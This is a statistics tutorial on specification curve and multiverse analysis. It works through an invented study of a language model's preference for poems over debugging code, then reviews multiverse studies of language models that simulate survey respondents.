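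## Building and reading a specification curve: a worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model prefers writing poems to debugging code. The numbers in this example are invented and small enough to check by hand. The researcher writes 50 task pairs, each with one poem and one bug, such as "Write a sonnet about a lighthouse" and "Find out why this function skips the last item". The model sees every pair in both orders and answers twice in each, so each prompt wording yields 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 replies.

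The researcher varies three choices. The format is either a forced choice or one that also allows the answer "no preference". The question is either "Which task would you prefer to do?" (wording 1) or "Which task would you rather take on?" (wording 2). A reply is undecided if the model refuses or answers "no preference". The researcher either drops undecided replies or counts each as half a vote for each task. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. Only the format and the wording change the prompt, so four prompts and 800 replies cover all eight.

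The two formats would normally get separate curves because the neutral option changes the estimand. This example combines them to make the common misreadings easier to see.

### From 800 replies to eight results

| Prompt | Poem | Code | Undecided | Poem share, undecided dropped | Poem share, undecided as half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, wording 1 | 130 | 60 | 10 | 130 / 190 = 0.684 | (130 + 5) / 200 = 0.675 |
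| Forced, wording 2 | 112 | 80 | 8 | 112 / 192 = 0.583 | (112 + 4) / 200 = 0.580 |
| Neutral, wording 1 | 50 | 30 | 120 | 50 / 80 = 0.625 | (50 + 60) / 200 = 0.550 |
| Neutral, wording 2 | 24 | 36 | 140 | 24 / 60 = 0.400 | (24 + 70) / 200 = 0.470 |

A share of 0.5 means no preference. Six of the eight shares are above 0.5, and the median, the midpoint of 0.580 and 0.583, rounds to 0.582. A researcher who ran only one specification could have reported that the model picks the poem 68% of the time or that it picks the code 60% of the time.

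Each share also needs a confidence interval, because another 200 replies would give a slightly different number. The usual 95% interval is the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error is the square root of the variance of a single reply divided by the number of replies. When the researcher drops undecided replies, a share p has variance p(1 − p). For the forced format with wording 1, this gives

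$$\sqrt{\frac{0.684 \times 0.316}{190}} = 0.034.$$

With half votes, each reply scores 1, ½ or 0. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score. For the neutral format with wording 1, that is (50 + 120 × ¼) / 200 − 0.55² = 0.0975, and the standard error is √(0.0975 / 200) = 0.022.

These formulas assume that the 200 replies are independent, but they come from only 50 task pairs. If the model likes the lighthouse sonnet, it will probably choose it in most of its four replies to that pair. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pooling repeated answers to one question gives the wrong standard error. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

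Survey statisticians correct for grouping with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also uses. It multiplies the variance by

$$1 + \rho(m - 1),$$

where m is the number of replies per group and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same group. The counts in the first table don't determine ρ, so the example needs an assumption. If the model's probability of choosing the poem were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the task pairs, ρ would be 1/3. With four replies per pair, the design effect is then 1 + (1/3) × 3 = 2, which doubles the variance and multiplies each standard error by 1.41.

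| Specification | Variance of one reply | Replies | Standard error if independent | Standard error with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, wording 1, dropped | 0.216 | 190 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Forced, wording 2, dropped | 0.243 | 192 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Neutral, wording 1, dropped | 0.234 | 80 | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| Neutral, wording 2, dropped | 0.240 | 60 | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Forced, wording 1, half votes | 0.207 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
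| Forced, wording 2, half votes | 0.234 | 200 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Neutral, wording 1, half votes | 0.098 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Neutral, wording 2, half votes | 0.074 | 200 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

With standard errors that assume independence, all six shares above 0.5 have intervals that exclude 0.5. After the correction, only two do, and both come from the same 200 replies.

The corrected intervals are still approximate. They assume that each task pair's replies are either all decided or all undecided, so that the 80 decided replies to the neutral prompt with wording 1 would come from 20 pairs. If the undecided replies were instead spread evenly across pairs, the design effect would be 1.2, and the interval for that prompt and wording would run from 0.509 to 0.741, just excluding 0.5. *GYROval* cites a common rule that standard errors corrected for grouping need about 50 groups, and *Don't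 Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A researcher with real replies would not need to assume a correlation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups. For this study, it would draw 50 task pairs at random, with repeats allowed, keep all the replies to each, and recalculate the share. After thousands of such rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated shares forms the interval.

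### The curve and its grid

*A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls the upper panel of the standard figure the outcome curve. On its own, the curve shows the range of results but not their causes. The grid beneath it has a column for each specification and a row for each option, and contains no results. When the two panels are aligned, a reader can see which options were used to produce each result.

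The table below shows the same figure turned on its side, so that each specification is a row.

| Poem share | 95% interval | Forced | Neutral | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Dropped | Half votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.225 to 0.575 | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| 0.470 | 0.417 to 0.523 | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| 0.550 | 0.489 to 0.611 | | ● | ● | | | ● |
| 0.580 | 0.485 to 0.675 | ● | | | ● | | ● |
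| 0.583 | 0.485 to 0.682 | ● | | | ● | ● | |
| 0.625 | 0.475 to 0.775 | | ● | ● | | ● | |
| 0.675 | 0.586 to 0.764 | ● | | ● | | | ● |
| 0.684 | 0.591 to 0.778 | ● | | ● | | ● | |

A reader can start from a result and look up the choices behind it. For example, both shares below 0.5 come from the neutral format with wording 2. The reader can also start from an option and see where its marks fall. The marks for the forced format and for wording 1 are mostly towards the bottom of the table, where the poem share is high, so both options raise the result. The marks for the two ways of treating undecided replies are spread through the table with no obvious trend.

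In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, a section of an online textbook, Poldrack fitted 48 models of how the length of a penguin's bill relates to its depth, using real data on 333 penguins of three species. Most models showed that longer bills are deeper, but some showed the opposite, significantly. Every model with the opposite result had left out the penguin's species. Within each species longer bills are deeper, but the species differ in such a way that the relationship reverses when they are pooled. The grid showed which choice mattered, but Poldrack had to go back to the measurements to learn why. In the poem example, the researcher should likewise read the replies to the neutral prompt with wording 2.

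The intervals show a different kind of uncertainty from the spread of the points. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) proposes representing each specification by a probability distribution rather than a single number, because similar estimates can have very different uncertainty. The shares 0.625 and 0.675 differ by only five percentage points, but the interval for 0.625 is much wider and includes 0.5. Collecting more replies would narrow every interval, but the gap between 0.400 and 0.684 would remain if the wording and format really do change the model's answers.

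Colour can mark which intervals exclude the value that means no effect. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, where they rerun a study of whether news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. All of their estimates across 144 specifications were positive, but some intervals included zero. They also recommend reporting specifications that fail to run, which researchers usually leave out. In a preference study, a specification that drops neutral answers would fail if the model gave only neutral answers, because the denominator would be zero. That specification should still appear in the grid, with a gap in the curve above it.

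A figure with eight specifications is easy to read, but Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, estimate that the grid blurs once a curve has more than 200 to 300. Plotting only a sample leaves out part of the curve. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest results, the 50 highest and 200 chosen at random from the other 1,628, so the figure includes all of those 100 results but only 12% of the rest. A purely random sample can miss the extremes. When Krähmer and Young drew 150 of 1,024 simulated specifications, the highest estimate fell from 10 to 8.

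Their alternative replaces the curve with a smooth plot of how many results fall at each value. Below it, they divide the range of results into segments and shade each option by how often it occurs there. The figure stays readable with millions of specifications, but readers can no longer look up individual ones. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that current plots already make individual specifications hard to interpret. For a study with only a few hundred specifications, publishing a sortable, filterable table with the figure would solve much of this problem.

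### How much each choice contributes

The share of variance, η², puts a number on what the grid shows by eye. It is the part of the spread in results that goes with one choice:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_i (\bar{y}_{o(i)} - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here yᵢ is the result of specification i, ȳ is the average of all the results, and the remaining term is the average result for the option that specification i uses.

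The eight shares average 57.1%. Their squared distances from that average, in squared percentage points and in the order of the sorted table, are 292.2, 101.9, 4.4, 0.8, 1.5, 29.2, 108.3 and 128.3, which add up to about 667. This total is the denominator for every choice.

For the format, the four forced-choice shares average 63.1 and the four neutral ones average 51.1. Each average is 5.97 points from the overall average, so the numerator is 8 × 5.97² = 285, and η² is 285 / 667 = 43%. The same calculation gives η² for the other choices.

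| Choice | Averages for its two options | Gap | Sum of squares | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Forced 63.1, neutral 51.1 | 11.9 points | 285 | 43% |
| Wording | Wording 1 63.4, wording 2 50.8 | 12.5 points | 314 | 47% |
| Undecided replies | Dropped 57.3, half votes 56.9 | 0.4 points | 0.4 | 0.06% |
| Interactions | | | 68 | 10% |

Interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another, account for the spread that remains after considering each choice on its own. With only one result per specification, part of every row in this table is also sampling noise. If the errors of the four prompts are independent, the 12.5-point gap between the wordings has an interval of roughly 2 to 23 points. Both wordings cover the same 50 task pairs, so the researcher could probably narrow this interval by comparing the wordings pair by pair, as Miller recommends for comparing two models.

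The table suggests that the treatment of undecided replies hardly matters. But it looks quite different when the researcher examines each prompt separately.

| Prompt | Dropped | Half votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, wording 1 | 68.4 | 67.5 | −0.9 |
| Forced, wording 2 | 58.3 | 58.0 | −0.3 |
| Neutral, wording 1 | 62.5 | 55.0 | −7.5 |
| Neutral, wording 2 | 40.0 | 47.0 | +7.0 |

Under the neutral format, switching to half votes moves the results for the two wordings by about seven points in opposite directions, so their average barely changes. Half votes pull a share towards 50%, more strongly when more replies are undecided. With wording 1, 60% of replies are undecided and the share starts 12.5 points above 50%, so it falls by 0.6 × 12.5 = 7.5 points. With wording 2, 70% are undecided and the share starts 10 points below 50%, so it rises by 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The forced format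 has few undecided replies, so its results hardly change.

The handling of undecided replies affects the results mainly through its interactions with the other choices. Interactions account for 10% of the variance, with about 4.3% from wording and undecided replies, 3.6% from all three choices together, and 2.2% from format and wording. Adding every part that involves undecided replies raises that choice's total from 0.06% to 8%. The sorted table also shows that the choice matters, because dropping undecided replies produces both the lowest and the highest result. A researcher who dismissed the choice because of its 0.06% and always dropped undecided replies would report that allowing a neutral answer with wording 2 turns a preference for poems into a 60–40 preference for code. If each undecided reply counted as half a vote for each option, the same replies would look close to an even split.

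Another common mistake is to read a large η² as a large effect. The shares of variance always add up to 100%, whether the results run from 40% to 68% or from 50.0% to 50.3%. If every result in the example were ten times closer to the average, the gap between the wordings would shrink from 12.5 points to 1.25, but η² would still be 47%.

Comparing η² between studies can be even more misleading. Wording has a larger effect in the neutral format (15.3 points) than in the forced format (9.8 points), but when each format is analyzed separately, its η² is lower in the neutral format (82%, compared with 99.5%). This is because almost nothing else varies within the forced format, while the treatment of undecided replies adds spread within the neutral format.

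Krähmer and Young avoid this problem by measuring influence in the units of the result, as the average change in the estimate when the researcher switches from one option to another. In the hurricane data, departing from the original treatment of outliers raised the estimate by an average of 1.37 to 1.93 deaths per storm, while the way of scoring a name's femininity made little difference. For the poem example, this measure is the column of gaps. It is easier to interpret than η², but it also misses effects that cancel, and it would also give the treatment of undecided replies only 0.4 points. Researchers should report both the gaps and the largest interactions.

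### Counting specifications

Hall and colleagues use the term "illusion of probability" for the mistake of reading "six of eight specifications favour poems" as a 75% chance that the model prefers poems. The share of specifications with a given result would be a probability only if the specifications were independent and each were equally likely to be correct. But researchers choose them by judgement and run many of them on the same data.

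The eight specifications in the example come from only four sets of replies, one per prompt. Counting undecided replies as half votes never moves a share across 50%, so the two ways of treating these replies always favour the same task. "Six of eight specifications" therefore contains no more information about direction than "three of four prompts". The two treatments differ by less than a point in the forced format, but by seven points or more in the neutral format. Because whether two options are redundant can depend on the other choices, the researcher should keep both in the grid but count prompts when reporting direction.

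Extra wordings can distort this count, just as they can distort a median. If we added two close paraphrases of wording 1 and the model answered them exactly as it answered the original, 14 of 16 specifications (88%) would favour poems. If we instead added two paraphrases of wording 2, on the same assumption, 10 of 16 (63%) would.

Simonsohn and colleagues point out that a negative estimate in the hurricane study requires an unusual combination of choices, and they call such an estimate atypical. That fairly describes their list of specifications, but it doesn't make a negative true effect improbable.

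Hall and colleagues recommend instead treating any result that appears in the multiverse as a possible result of reasonable choices, however rarely it occurs. In the poem example, a researcher can treat each interval as a bell curve describing what they should believe about the true share if that specification is the right one. The probability that the share is above 0.5 is then about 13% under the neutral format with wording 2, and more than 99.9% under the forced format with wording 1. This gives a range of probabilities, from 13% to nearly 100%, rather than a single figure of 75%.

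Rohrer and colleagues acknowledge that such a wide range is not very satisfying. They add that this reading makes sense only if every specification is justified, since a reader who rejects a specification has no reason to consider its result possible. For example, a reader who thinks "take on" makes the tasks sound like burdens could reject wording 2, leaving four specifications that all favour poems.

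The example is easier to interpret with the two formats separated, because each has its own estimand. When the model has to choose, it picks the poem in 58% to 68% of cases, with a median of 63%. When it can decline, it states no preference or refuses in 60% to 70% of its replies, and the rest favour poems under one wording and code under the other. A joint test can assess whether chance alone could produce a curve like this.

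## Testing all the specifications together

Six of the eight specifications in the poems-and-code example favoured poems. If the specifications were independent tosses of a fair coin, six or more would come up heads 14.5% of the time (37 of 256 possible sequences). That figure doesn't apply here because the specifications share data and tend to agree. The eight results amount to at most four independent tosses, one per prompt, and four tosses give three or more heads 31% of the time. The four prompts also use the same 50 task pairs, so if the poems on the list happen to be unusually appealing, all four prompts will tend to favour poems. In the extreme case where all eight specifications always agree, a model with no general preference would favour poems in six or more of them half the time.

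How closely the specifications move together depends on the data, and no simple formula supplies the answer. A joint test finds it by simulation.

### Simulating data with no effect

In the version that Simonsohn and colleagues developed, the researcher alters the data to remove the effect, draws a new dataset from the altered data, and runs every specification on it. The researcher repeats this several hundred times to see what range of curves chance alone can produce, then checks whether the real curve falls outside that range.

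In an experiment, researchers can remove the effect by shuffling the randomly assigned treatment. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names 500 times, leaving each storm's deaths and damage in place, and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. This method assumes exchangeability, meaning that any storm could have received any name. The hurricane data fit that assumption poorly, because storms before 1979 all had names of one gender.

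Shuffling doesn't work for observational data. Nobody assigns teenagers their hours of phone use, and shuffling the hours would break their link with well-being but also their link with everything else, such as closeness to parents. The researcher instead subtracts the estimated effect from the outcome,

$$y^*_k = y - b_k x,$$

where b_k is the estimate from specification k. If a specification finds that each hour on the phone lowers well-being by 0.1, a teenager who spends three hours gets 0.3 added back. Running the same specification on the altered outcome then gives an estimate of exactly zero. The researcher draws rows from the dataset at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, and refits every specification on the same rows. Using the same rows each time makes the simulated specifications move together as the real ones do.

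The researcher reduces each curve to a single number to compare the real curve with the simulated ones. The 2020 version of the method uses three such statistics: the median effect, the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction, and the average Z, which is roughly the average of each estimate divided by its standard error. The 2015 version used the share of estimates with the same sign instead of the average Z, and its results show why sign alone is weak evidence.

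| Published finding | Median effect | p, median | p, number significant | p, number with the predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths | .459 | .850 | .156 |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer calls back | 3.1 points fewer | < .002 | < .002 | .125 |
| Distinctively Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less | .030 | .162 | .13 |

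All 90 specifications of the résumé callback finding had the predicted sign, but the p-value for this result is .125. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties with the real data as half, so all 90 estimates must have shared a sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets, where names had no effect. For the hurricane finding, 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least as many significant specifications as the 37 in the real data, so that count is not evidence of an effect. For the callback finding, the median is significant but the other two statistics aren't, so a researcher should choose the statistic before seeing the results.

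Average Z, like sign, can mislead a reader who treats the specifications as independent. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, the guide to a software package for these analyses, includes an example with 24 specifications in which the outcome had been shuffled to remove any real relationship. The combined Z was −5.3. With 24 independent tests, a value that extreme would occur by chance about once in ten million times, but the joint test gave it a p-value of .13.

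Evidence on how well the test works is mixed. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated count data that violated the assumptions of Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. Single regressions found nonexistent effects more than 40% of the time, while the joint test's false-positive rate was at or just above the intended 5%. The statistic based on Z-values was the best at detecting real effects. But according to a summary by IOPS, a graduate school for psychometrics, Richard Artner's 2022 thesis at KU Leuven found in extensive simulations that the procedure often produces invalid p-values and that simpler alternatives did better in every scenario studied.

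The subtraction step does nothing in a logistic regression, the usual model for answers recorded as 1 or 0, as Girardi, Vesely and colleagues show in *Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (2024). This matters particularly for language models, whose answers are often recorded that way. The subtraction is done on the log-odds scale, where a recorded 1 is plus infinity and a recorded 0 is minus infinity. Subtracting a finite number leaves both unchanged, so the effect stays in the data that are supposed to lack it. The current version of specr does not allow the test on logistic regressions. Its developers also withdrew an earlier version of the function because a resampling mistake made its p-values too small.

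### Flipping the labels, pair by pair

A preference study can avoid this problem because its design includes something that can be shuffled. The test below adapts the shuffling procedure to such a study and is not part of the method Simonsohn and colleagues published.

Suppose the model has no preference between poems and debugging, and it has seen each task pair in both orders. The labels "poem" and "code" are then exchangeable within the pair, meaning that swapping them would give equally likely data. Both orders are needed because a bias towards option A would otherwise break this symmetry.

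Suppose a small study has six task pairs and three forced-choice wordings. The model answers each pair four times per wording, twice in each order. Each invented number below is a tilt, the number of replies that chose the poem minus the number that chose the code.

| Task pair | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
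| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Share choosing the poem | 75% | 67% | 63% |

The median total is 8, which corresponds to a poem share of 67%. The test then works as follows.

1. Toss a coin for each task pair. On tails, swap the pair's labels in all three wordings, which reverses the sign of every number in its row.
2. Recalculate the three totals and their median.
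3. Repeat B times and count how often the new median is at least as far from zero as the real one.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number at least as extreme}}{B + 1}.$$

The extra 1 stands for the real data, which are one of the possible patterns. With 999 random patterns, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001. Six pairs allow only 64 patterns, so the test can include them all. In 22 of them, including the real one, the median is 8 or more in either direction, which gives p = 22/64 = 0.34. With 50 pairs there are more than a quadrillion patterns, so the test uses a random sample.

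Each coin toss must apply to all the wordings at once. Separate tosses for each wording would treat the wordings as independent, so extreme medians would become rarer. In this example, the p-value would drop from 0.34 to 0.14 even though the data are the same.

The test assumes that, without a general preference, the tilts are symmetric, so a pair that leans towards the poem by a certain amount is as likely to be on the list as one that leans equally towards the code. Individual pairs may still lean heavily. The assumption fails if the model slightly favours the poem in nine pairs out of ten and strongly favours the code in the tenth, even if the average tilt is zero. With few pairs, this failure could distort the p-value. A proof by Girardi and colleagues for a related test suggests that the problem fades as the number of pairs grows, provided that no single pair dominates the total.

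### Why the task pair is the unit

In the small study, the model chose the poem in 49 of 72 replies. A test that treated these as 72 independent coin tosses would give a p-value of about 0.003, roughly a hundred times smaller than the 0.34 from the label-flipping test. But the coin-toss test only addresses whether the model would choose poems again if someone repeated the same six questions. A claim about poems and code in general requires knowing whether it would choose poems given six other questions of the same kind, which the label-flipping test addresses.

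Replies are also a poor unit of analysis because a researcher can easily generate more of them. If the researcher collected ten times as many, and they split in the same proportions, the coin-toss p-value would fall below 10⁻²⁰. The label-flipping p-value would still be exactly 0.34, because every number in the table, including the median, would be ten times larger. At temperature zero, the extra replies would mostly repeat the existing ones.

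More replies help a little when sampling noise obscures which option the model prefers in a pair, but they can't replace more pairs. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, even if the model chooses the poem every time. With six pairs, the minimum is 0.03.

In many studies even the pairs overlap. When a researcher compares every task with every other, one very appealing sonnet appears in dozens of pairs and affects the results of all of them. The unit is then the task, so the researcher can shuffle which tasks are labeled poems and which are labeled code, then recalculate every specification with the new labels.

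The worked example with 50 pairs doesn't specify how the replies split within each pair, so it allows only a rough test. The four forced-choice specifications have a median of 63%. Under the earlier assumption about grouping, that median would have a p-value of about 0.01 if each pair leaned the same way under both wordings, and a smaller one otherwise. The four specifications with a neutral option have a median of 51%, which could easily occur by chance.

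### What a significant joint test means

The joint null hypothesis is that the effect is zero in every specification. Rejecting it shows only that the effect is not zero in at least one. A reader who sees "the specification curve was significant" will probably think the finding holds across specifications, which is a much stronger claim. Rohrer and colleagues cite Artner's thesis on this point and ask whether the null hypothesis is sensible and matches how researchers tend to interpret their findings.

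The choice of statistic narrows the gap somewhat. A median far from 50% requires at least half the specifications to lean the same way, so one odd wording can't produce it. But a median can miss real effects in opposite directions. In the neutral format of the worked example, one wording favours poems and the other favours code. If both effects were real, the joint null would be false, but a test on the median would almost never detect it. A test on the average absolute Z-value could detect it but wouldn't show which task the model prefers.

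A more serious difficulty is that the null hypothesis concerns the specifications' estimates rather than the quantity the researcher wants to know. Semken and Rossell worry about specifications that are biased because they omit an important control. The joint test then correctly rejects its null hypothesis, but the rejection doesn't answer the researcher's question. In a preference study, a wording that makes one task sound like a burden can cause the same problem. It can push the result away from 50% in every pair, and more data will only strengthen the rejection.

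This is why the developers of specr initially chose not to add a joint test to their package. They agree with Del Giudice and Gangestad that analysts often can't tell whether a choice is truly arbitrary, and they call a joint test futile when the choices aren't. They eventually added one because users kept asking, and their guide still warns of misuse. Their concern is reasonable, though testing different estimands separately addresses part of it. A joint test on forced-choice wordings alone has a clear meaning, but if it also includes prompts with a neutral option, its p-value doesn't apply to either format.

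### Finding out which specifications hold up

A significant joint test doesn't show which specifications have an effect, and picking out the individually significant ones brings back the selective reporting that the method was meant to prevent. The standard protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the hurricane study, with 1,728 specifications, it would require a p-value below 0.00003. This is far too strict because the specifications overlap so much that there are many fewer than 1,728 independent chances of a false positive.

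PIMA, the method of Girardi and colleagues, uses the overlap between specifications. For each observation in each specification, it multiplies the part of the predictor that the controls don't explain by the part of the outcome that they don't explain. If the two are related, these products mostly have the same sign and add up to a large total. PIMA then flips the signs of the products at random, with the same flips in every specification, to see what totals would appear if there were no relationship. Unlike the subtraction method, PIMA works for logistic regression and doesn't need to refit every model for each simulated dataset.

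The flips give a p-value for the joint null, as before, and an adjusted p-value for each specification. For every set of flips, the researcher records the largest standardised total in any specification, and then compares each real total with these maximums. A specification whose real total exceeds 95% of them is significant even if the researcher picked it after seeing all the results. PIMA can also put a lower limit on the share of specifications with a real effect, without identifying them. For example, a researcher could report with 95% confidence that the effect exists in at least 60% of the specifications. This is closer to what readers want to know than whether it exists in at least one.

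These guarantees hold only if the researcher fixes the set of specifications in advance. The usual form of the test also does not account for direction, so the 60% could include some specifications that favour poems and others that favour code. Girardi and colleagues did not simulate the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction, partly because controlling errors about direction across many tests is itself a hard problem.

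PIMA flips the sign of each observation separately, which assumes that the observations are independent, but four replies to one task pair are not. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends the approach to grouped data. It describes an earlier method by Andreella and colleagues that summarises each group and then flips the signs of the summaries, though only for one specification at a time. The tilts in the table above are summaries of this kind, so a preference study with a simple design can get the same protection by treating each task pair as one observation.

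### Reporting the size of the preference

Even a valid joint test can reject the null for a preference too small to matter. On the same assumption about grouping, a researcher with about 4,800 task pairs would find a 51% poem share significant in a single forced-choice specification. Another model could write that many pairs in an afternoon. Adding task pairs is only a little harder than adding replies, so a small p-value may reflect the number of pairs more than the strength of the model's preference.

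Rohrer and colleagues object more generally to pursuing a "correct" p-value, because they think it distracts researchers from more useful scientific goals. They expect multiverse analysis to lead eventually towards multilevel models. In a preference study, these models would estimate both the average preference and how much it varies across wordings.

Until then, a median with an interval, reported alongside the range of results, is usually more informative than a joint test. The researcher can get the interval by resampling whole task pairs and recording the median across specifications each time. In the worked example, the forced-choice median would have an interval of roughly 54% to 72%, and the neutral-option median would be reported with its range of results, 40% to 63%. These figures show readers that the forced-choice preference is moderate and that the neutral-option preference depends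 on the wording. The p-values, about 0.01 for the first and far from significant for the second, would not show either fact.

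## What full multiverse studies of language models have found

Three multiverse analyses of language models cover enough specifications to compare with the hurricane and résumé studies. One measures a bias in numerical estimates, and the other two measure how closely models can imitate survey respondents. None measures a model's own preferences, but the results are still relevant to preference studies because the researchers faced many of the same choices, such as the model, the wording and the temperature.

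### Anchoring and simulated respondents

Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring fully crosses six choices. It uses nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, three system message options (a human-like persona, an incentive or no message), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor (as part of a comparison, embedded in the text or as an incidental detail), five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

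Each specification yields an anchoring index, which in its standard form is the difference between the typical estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. If the anchors are 100 and 200 and the typical estimates are 140 and 180, the index is 40 / 100 = 0.4, which is within the usual human range. A negative index, as in some of Vaccaro's specifications, means the estimates moved away from the anchor, and an index above 1 means the estimates differed by more than the anchors did.

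Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. This caution is justified because several of the six choices change the question. A claim about anchoring might concern one model, one distance and one way of presenting the anchor, which gives 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, each with 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 specifications. The full range covers all 81, so it could be wide even if the results within each combination were fairly stable. Vaccaro reports the range but not the share of variance associated with each choice, which another researcher could calculate from the public data.

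*The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, examines a method that social scientists increasingly use: they ask a model to answer a survey as a particular kind of person would, and treat the replies as a substitute for human data. The paper lists six choices that such studies leave undisclosed: the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system message, the temperature, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. These choices give 2,592 combinations across six models. Crainic and colleagues ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters, and measured the gap between simulated supporters of the two parties.

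The gap had a consistent direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications on the three questions, with p below 0.0001 for each. A permutation test on shuffled data, used to estimate how much agreement chance would produce, put the threshold at about 49%. Shuffled data should give about half on average, but specifications that share data tend to give gaps in the same direction, so the upper end of the shuffled results would be a stricter threshold than the middle.

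The choice that explained the most variance depended on the question. On gun control it was the framing (η² = 0.160), followed by the model (0.065). On the other two questions it was the model. Since no other choice explained more than the model did on gun control, the six choices on their own account for at most about 0.160 + 5 × 0.065 = 0.485 of the variance there. Roughly half or more therefore came from interactions between choices or from sampling noise.

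To test whether framing outweighed the model on gun control, Crainic and colleagues used Fisher's r-to-z method, treating the square root of each share as a correlation. The correlations were 0.40 for framing and 0.25 for the model, a significant difference (z = 2.65, p = 0.008). The test usually assumes independent results from two separate samples, but both correlations come from one set of overlapping specifications, so the p-value is only approximate.

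The simulated partisan gap was also too large. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, it was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real voters in the ANES. A result can therefore hold across nearly every specification and still misrepresent the voters being simulated. The models may all exaggerate partisan differences, and rewording the prompts would not reveal this without human data for comparison.

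One proposal is a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard for research that uses language models. If researchers disclosed all six choices, readers could at least locate the published result on the specification curve.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared simulated answers with those of the 85 individual people the models were imitating. These people had completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world (the idea that people generally get what they deserve) and the other comparing a person's gut feelings towards European Americans and African Americans.

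Cummins varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the information given about each person (none, age and gender, or a longer profile), and whether the questions were asked all at once, one scale at a time, or one by one. Four models were each run at two levels of reasoning effort and five were each run at four temperatures, which gives (4 × 2 + 5 × 4) × 3 × 3 = 252 specifications.

The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people. The simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the 232 specifications with usable results. The average was 0.21, close to the human figure, but a researcher who ran only one specification could have reported a very different result. The most accurate specification used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with long profiles and one question at a time, and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18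 at 1.5.

Some of this spread is noise. With 85 simulated people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the fall from 0.24 to 0.00 could be chance, though the fall to −0.18 is harder to explain that way. Cummins looked separately at 31 specifications with a temperature of zero, where sampling adds very little noise, and found the same range of −0.40 to 0.78. This suggests that the choices cause much of the spread. But at temperature zero, a model given only age and gender will answer almost identically for everyone who shares them, so those correlations rest on fewer distinct answers and may be erratic. Running every specification twice would have measured the noise directly.

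The human benchmark is uncertain too. Cummins split the 85 people at random into two halves 1,000 times and found that the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. A simulated correlation typically differed from the one in a human half by 0.26, which is hardly worse. With so few people, the data can't reliably separate good specifications from bad ones. The specification that did best on one half of the people had an error of 0.003 on that half and 0.381 on the other. The specification that most often beat the human benchmark, in 89% of splits, gave the model no information about the people it was imitating.

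Cummins also tested which choices went with accuracy, using five measures of it. The paper reports F statistics, which convert to shares of variance by

$$\eta^2 = \frac{d_1 F}{d_1 F + d_2},$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the two degrees of freedom of the test. For example, an F of 70.7 with 2 and 243 degrees of freedom gives 141.5 / 384.5 = 37%.

| Measure of accuracy | Reasoning or non-reasoning model | Information about the person | Grouping of the questions |
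|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking people on belief in a just world | 2% | 37% | 0.3% |
| Ranking people on gut feelings | 0.2% | 11% | 3% |
| Distribution of answers on belief in a just world | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| Distribution of answers on gut feelings | 8% | 0.2% | 7% |
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.7% | 8% | 1% |

Information about the person mattered most on four of the five measures and hardly at all on the fifth. The column for models understates how much the choice of model matters, because it sorts nine models into only two groups. No specification was best at everything. Those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to have a larger error in the correlation between the scales.

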